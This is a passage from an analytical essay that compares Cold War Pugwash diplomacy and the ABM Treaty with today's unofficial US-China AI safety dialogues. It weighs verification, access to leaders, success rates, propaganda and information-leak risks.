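| Other contacts were scarce | Yes, especially in 1957 | No, though frank talk about security is still uncommon |
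| The same people met repeatedly | Yes, with gaps | Yes in at least one series |
| There was one weapon system to limit | Interceptors and their radars | Only for narrow uses of AI |
| Leaders already leaned toward an agreement | Yes, by about 1970 | Toward talks, but not toward limits on themselves |
| Outsiders could check compliance | Mostly, by satellite | Not yet |
| Governments controlled the technology | Yes | No |

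Access to leaders mattered most in the Pugwash case. *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* explains that insights from the meetings reached policymakers quickly because many participants advised governments, ran academies or moved in and out of office. Several Chinese participants in the AI dialogues have similar standing, including Gao, who has lectured the Politburo, and Yao, who has exchanged letters with Xi. Hi-Network reports that Chinese officials attended the 2024 Beijing meeting.

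On the American side, former officials such as Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, both members of the Brookings–Tsinghua group, know how to reach the government. But a new administration may not want to hear from them. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks, describes the Trump administration as "relatively cold" toward reviving the official dialogue for most of its first year. Participants may also know the wrong officials. Kubbig thought China's foreign ministry would be the best contact, but a Treasury secretary and a vice premier led the 2026 official talks.

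Contact between American and Chinese researchers is no longer scarce. They collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Chinese researchers can also read most Western work on the subject online. A single AI dialogue is therefore less likely than an early Pugwash meeting to change minds that would not have changed without it.

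However, two people can write a technical paper together without discussing what their governments should limit. After years of contact, the Geopolitechs writer was struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety". Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that unofficial talks have covered loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks, terminology and confidence-building. A column in Jewish World Review counts a dozen informal Chinese-Western discussions since 2023. A dozen is not many for so many topics, so conversations like those Doty's group held may still be rare.

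The Brookings–Tsinghua group comes closest to the repeated meetings of the 1960s. It has met for seven years, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) Edelman attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than trust. Mutual interest may be enough when both sides fear the same third party, such as a terrorist group seeking a biological weapon. Trust matters more when one side has to rely on what the other says about its own systems.

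The Cold War talks also had more time. According to British Pugwash, Millionshchikov later recorded that he had privately come to oppose missile defense at a Pugwash meeting in 1964, but he did not say so publicly until Sochi in 1969, a month before SALT opened. The group gives no source for the private record. If it is genuine, it is better evidence of persuasion than the memories of the two Americans, and it would explain why he was so guarded in front of a Soviet general in 1967. His public statement is weaker evidence, because by late 1969 Moscow may already have decided to cut back its own system, leaving him free to speak.

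Either way, he waited five years to state his private view publicly. The treaty was signed more than eight years after the Udaipur meeting, and the same interval after the Ditchley meeting of 2023 would end in early 2032. Edelman says officials in both Beijing and Washington now complain that AI is moving faster than their governments. A scientist persuaded by a dialogue this year might not get permission to say so until companies had already deployed the systems that worried him.

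Some uses of AI give negotiators an equivalent of the interceptor, though AI in general does not. The Rome workshop recommended rules for particular applications, above all a ban on letting AI make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues see evidence from unofficial talks that the two governments could reach an initial consensus on which dangerous capabilities to test for and where to set red lines. Pugwash's governing council is more cautious. It declared after the Hiroshima conference that countries need a common understanding of how AI might enter nuclear and other military systems before they can set specific standards or controls (Pugwash, 2025). Scientists can help build that understanding, but the Americans were past that stage by 1964, when they already knew what they wanted Moscow to give up.

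Leaders in both countries are inclined to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an official dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Before the summit, Chinese ambassador Xie Feng had suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off".

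But an agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists restricts people other than its signatories, so it is closer to the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons than to the ABM Treaty, which limited the two countries that signed it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged officials to use their September talks to consider the pace of the most advanced AI development. The announcements that followed included no limit on that development.

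The two cases also differ in what leaders would have to give up. Soviet leaders accepted limits on a missile defense system that was expensive and worked badly, but neither Washington nor Beijing sees AI that way. Scientists are less likely to find leaders who already want to do without a technology when it works well.

Checking compliance would be harder too. The 1972 treaty relied on satellites. They can also find a large data center, but they cannot show whether a model inside can copy itself or plan a cyberattack. The Venice statement that Noema reprinted proposes independent audits, audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories wrote mostly about what such methods might eventually do and asked for money to develop them.

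The Americans faced a version of this problem with the Tallinn system, whose missiles they could see but whose purpose they disputed for years. With AI it is much more common, because the same model can write commercial software and break into a network. The Rome workshop argued that difficulty in checking compliance should not delay agreement on basic norms. That is reasonable for a rule neither side gains much by breaking, such as keeping nuclear decisions in human hands, but it is a poor basis for limits on how capable a model may be, since a country that cheated could gain a great deal.

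Finally, the two governments owned the missiles, so an American scientist who persuaded McNamara had reached the man who would order the interceptors. But a Treasury secretary persuaded by a scientist about AI would still have to regulate private companies. As Edelman points out, no state has a monopoly on AI, and official United Nations meetings usually leave companies out. The Rome workshop found that AI companies influence which kinds of restraint people regard as realistic.

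Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor, hopes that disinterested scientists can counterbalance AI companies. But the scientists who opposed missile defense in Washington, such as Wiesner and York, were insiders whom officials had reason to listen to. The nearest equivalents today are the companies' own researchers, who have attended some dialogues but answer to their employers.

Company involvement could also make some agreements easier. Boeing and Airbus compete under common safety standards, and AI companies could do the same. Slaughter and Chehadé's model is the loose network of bodies that set the internet's technical rules. Such networks can coordinate members who want to cooperate, but they may be unwilling to punish one of them. When Ukraine asked in 2022 for the removal of Russia's national domain, the responsible authority declined.

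### How often unofficial talks work

Researchers study Pugwash because they think it succeeded, so the case can show what unofficial talks might achieve but not what they usually achieve. By late 2002 Pugwash had held more than 275 conferences, symposia and workshops, with a total attendance of over 10,000, according to figures from its website cited in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*. Its admirers credit it with about half a dozen major treaties. Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, also lists later meetings on the Middle East, Kashmir and North Korea, but doesn't credit any of them with a treaty. A Pugwash delegation visited Pyongyang in 2004, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The visit may still have been worthwhile, but researchers don't study it as a model.

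The success rate of dialogues like Pugwash depends on how many of them failed. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that Pugwash made the difference to the ABM Treaty. If nine similar dialogues achieved nothing, the average chance of such a success was 2.5 percent per dialogue. If ninety-nine achieved nothing, it was 0.25 percent. Studying Pugwash more closely would not reveal which figure is nearer the truth.

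Funders can accept low odds of success because talks are cheap. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made or advised on a $100,000 grant to the Brookings dialogue on AI. If that sum paid for a whole dialogue, each success would cost an average of $4 million at the higher odds and $40 million at the lower. Either would be a low price for a treaty that made war less likely. The more serious doubt is still whether the one apparent success was real.

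There is little research on the typical results of unofficial talks. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* explains how such talks could work but says it does not make a definitive case that they do. An earlier review for the same organization, by Stephen Clare, found one statistical analysis that linked unofficial talks with a better chance of an "effective outcome" in negotiations. That analysis was not an experiment, no later work has confirmed it, and its measure of success may not capture what matters. Cause is also hard to establish, because when two governments start to get along, they allow more unofficial meetings and sign more agreements, so the two would appear together even if the meetings had no effect.

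Supporters sometimes turn to psychology for better data. Experiments on contact between groups began with racial prejudice, for example among student roommates. A 2006 review of such studies found an average correlation of –0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge chose not to rely on this research, partly because countries may be in conflict over real interests and partly because changing a few individuals may not change a nation.

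Most of the remaining evidence comes from interviews with organizers, participants and officials, most of whom, like Rotblat and Doty, had a stake in the talks. Other writers set an easier standard. *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008) notes that the purpose of the Pugwash conferences is to bring influential people together and that they may therefore be said to fulfill it, but any conference that takes place would meet that standard.

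Advice on how to run dialogues has the same weakness. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) based the recommendations in *International AI safety dialogues* partly on research on comparable past events. Founders Pledge reports that nearly every organizer and participant it interviewed stressed meeting in person, and suggests that good hotels and evening drinks may be worth their cost. These may well help people talk frankly, but unsuccessful dialogues presumably had some of them too. Without studying those dialogues, nobody can tell which practices made a difference.

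A more modest benefit of dialogues would be to help officials understand each other before they meet. The talks on AI between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 are a recent test of this. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua group had been meeting for about five years, and other groups were also active. Either their members did not foresee the mismatch, or officials did not ask them or did not listen.

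Hass also says progress in his group has been uneven, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements. This fits the idea that a few successes account for most of the value. Uneven progress also makes failure hard to recognize, because a dialogue that will never produce anything looks much the same as one that is about to.

### Risks and replies

Critics accused Pugwash of spreading propaganda. In 1980 the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives received a report that Soviet delegates were using the conferences for propaganda, according to doc.surf's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Rotblat answered in 1998 that a few had obviously come to push the party line but that most were genuine scientists. This only partly answers the charge, since genuine scientists had also carried the Party's written directives in the 1950s. A better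 reply is that the American argument against missile defense contradicted Soviet policy, so the conferences brought unwelcome ideas to Moscow as well as spreading official Soviet ideas abroad.

Published statements from AI dialogues could give a government credit for caring about safety while it does nothing. Confidential talks offer less publicity, but outsiders cannot judge whether anyone said anything useful. The best protection is to look at what a statement would require. The Beijing red lines would restrict Chinese developers as well as American ones, so neither government could easily use them as propaganda.

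Officials worry more about leaks of technical knowledge than they did in the 1960s, because work on AI safety can also make AI more useful. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes the model easier to steer, which makes it both safer and more valuable to an army. Guest and Williams distinguish such leaks from the danger that participants reveal how advanced their country's systems are when their government wants that kept secret.

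Guest and Williams propose choosing subjects carefully. Participants can compare ways of testing models, discuss red lines, or share methods for spotting when a system behaves abnormally, with little risk of giving away either kind of information. Guest and Williams do not address espionage against people who attend. The talks are also meant to disclose some information, because a government that overestimates its rival may race harder. Theorists have not settled how disclosure affects a race. In one model that Guest and Williams cite, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, while in a later one this happens only when a small lead brings a large advantage.

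Some participants cannot speak freely. According to Founders Pledge, Chinese participants often read prepared statements in formal sessions and are more candid in side conversations. Each side usually expects the other to brief its government afterward. One American official who takes part in such talks assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on his group. As with the Soviet delegates, even a private remark may therefore be a message the speaker was told to deliver.

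At one series of unofficial nuclear talks, Chinese delegates said their country would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. The statement is reassuring but not binding. Organizers can compare such claims across several dialogues, question participants soon after a meeting, and look for outside evidence such as patterns in computer hardware supply. These checks are better for verifying facts than intentions.

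The last worry is that talks may replace policy, or that a government may give something up just to hold them. Guest and Williams note complaints from American policymakers that Washington has to make concessions to China merely to get a dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment wants the United States to reject any deal that loosens controls on AI chips in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. Such promises would be hard to check, and the chips would stay in China permanently.

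Unofficial groups have nothing to bargain with, which is one argument for using them. Edelman adds that governments can deny responsibility for what such groups discuss, and that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies. But a government that wants to avoid regulating its companies can point to the experts' meetings as a sign that somebody is dealing with the problem. Preventing this depends on what the meetings produce. Participants in the Rome workshop wanted to move from broad studies to practical proposals for verification, transparency and institutions, which officials would at least have to accept or refuse.
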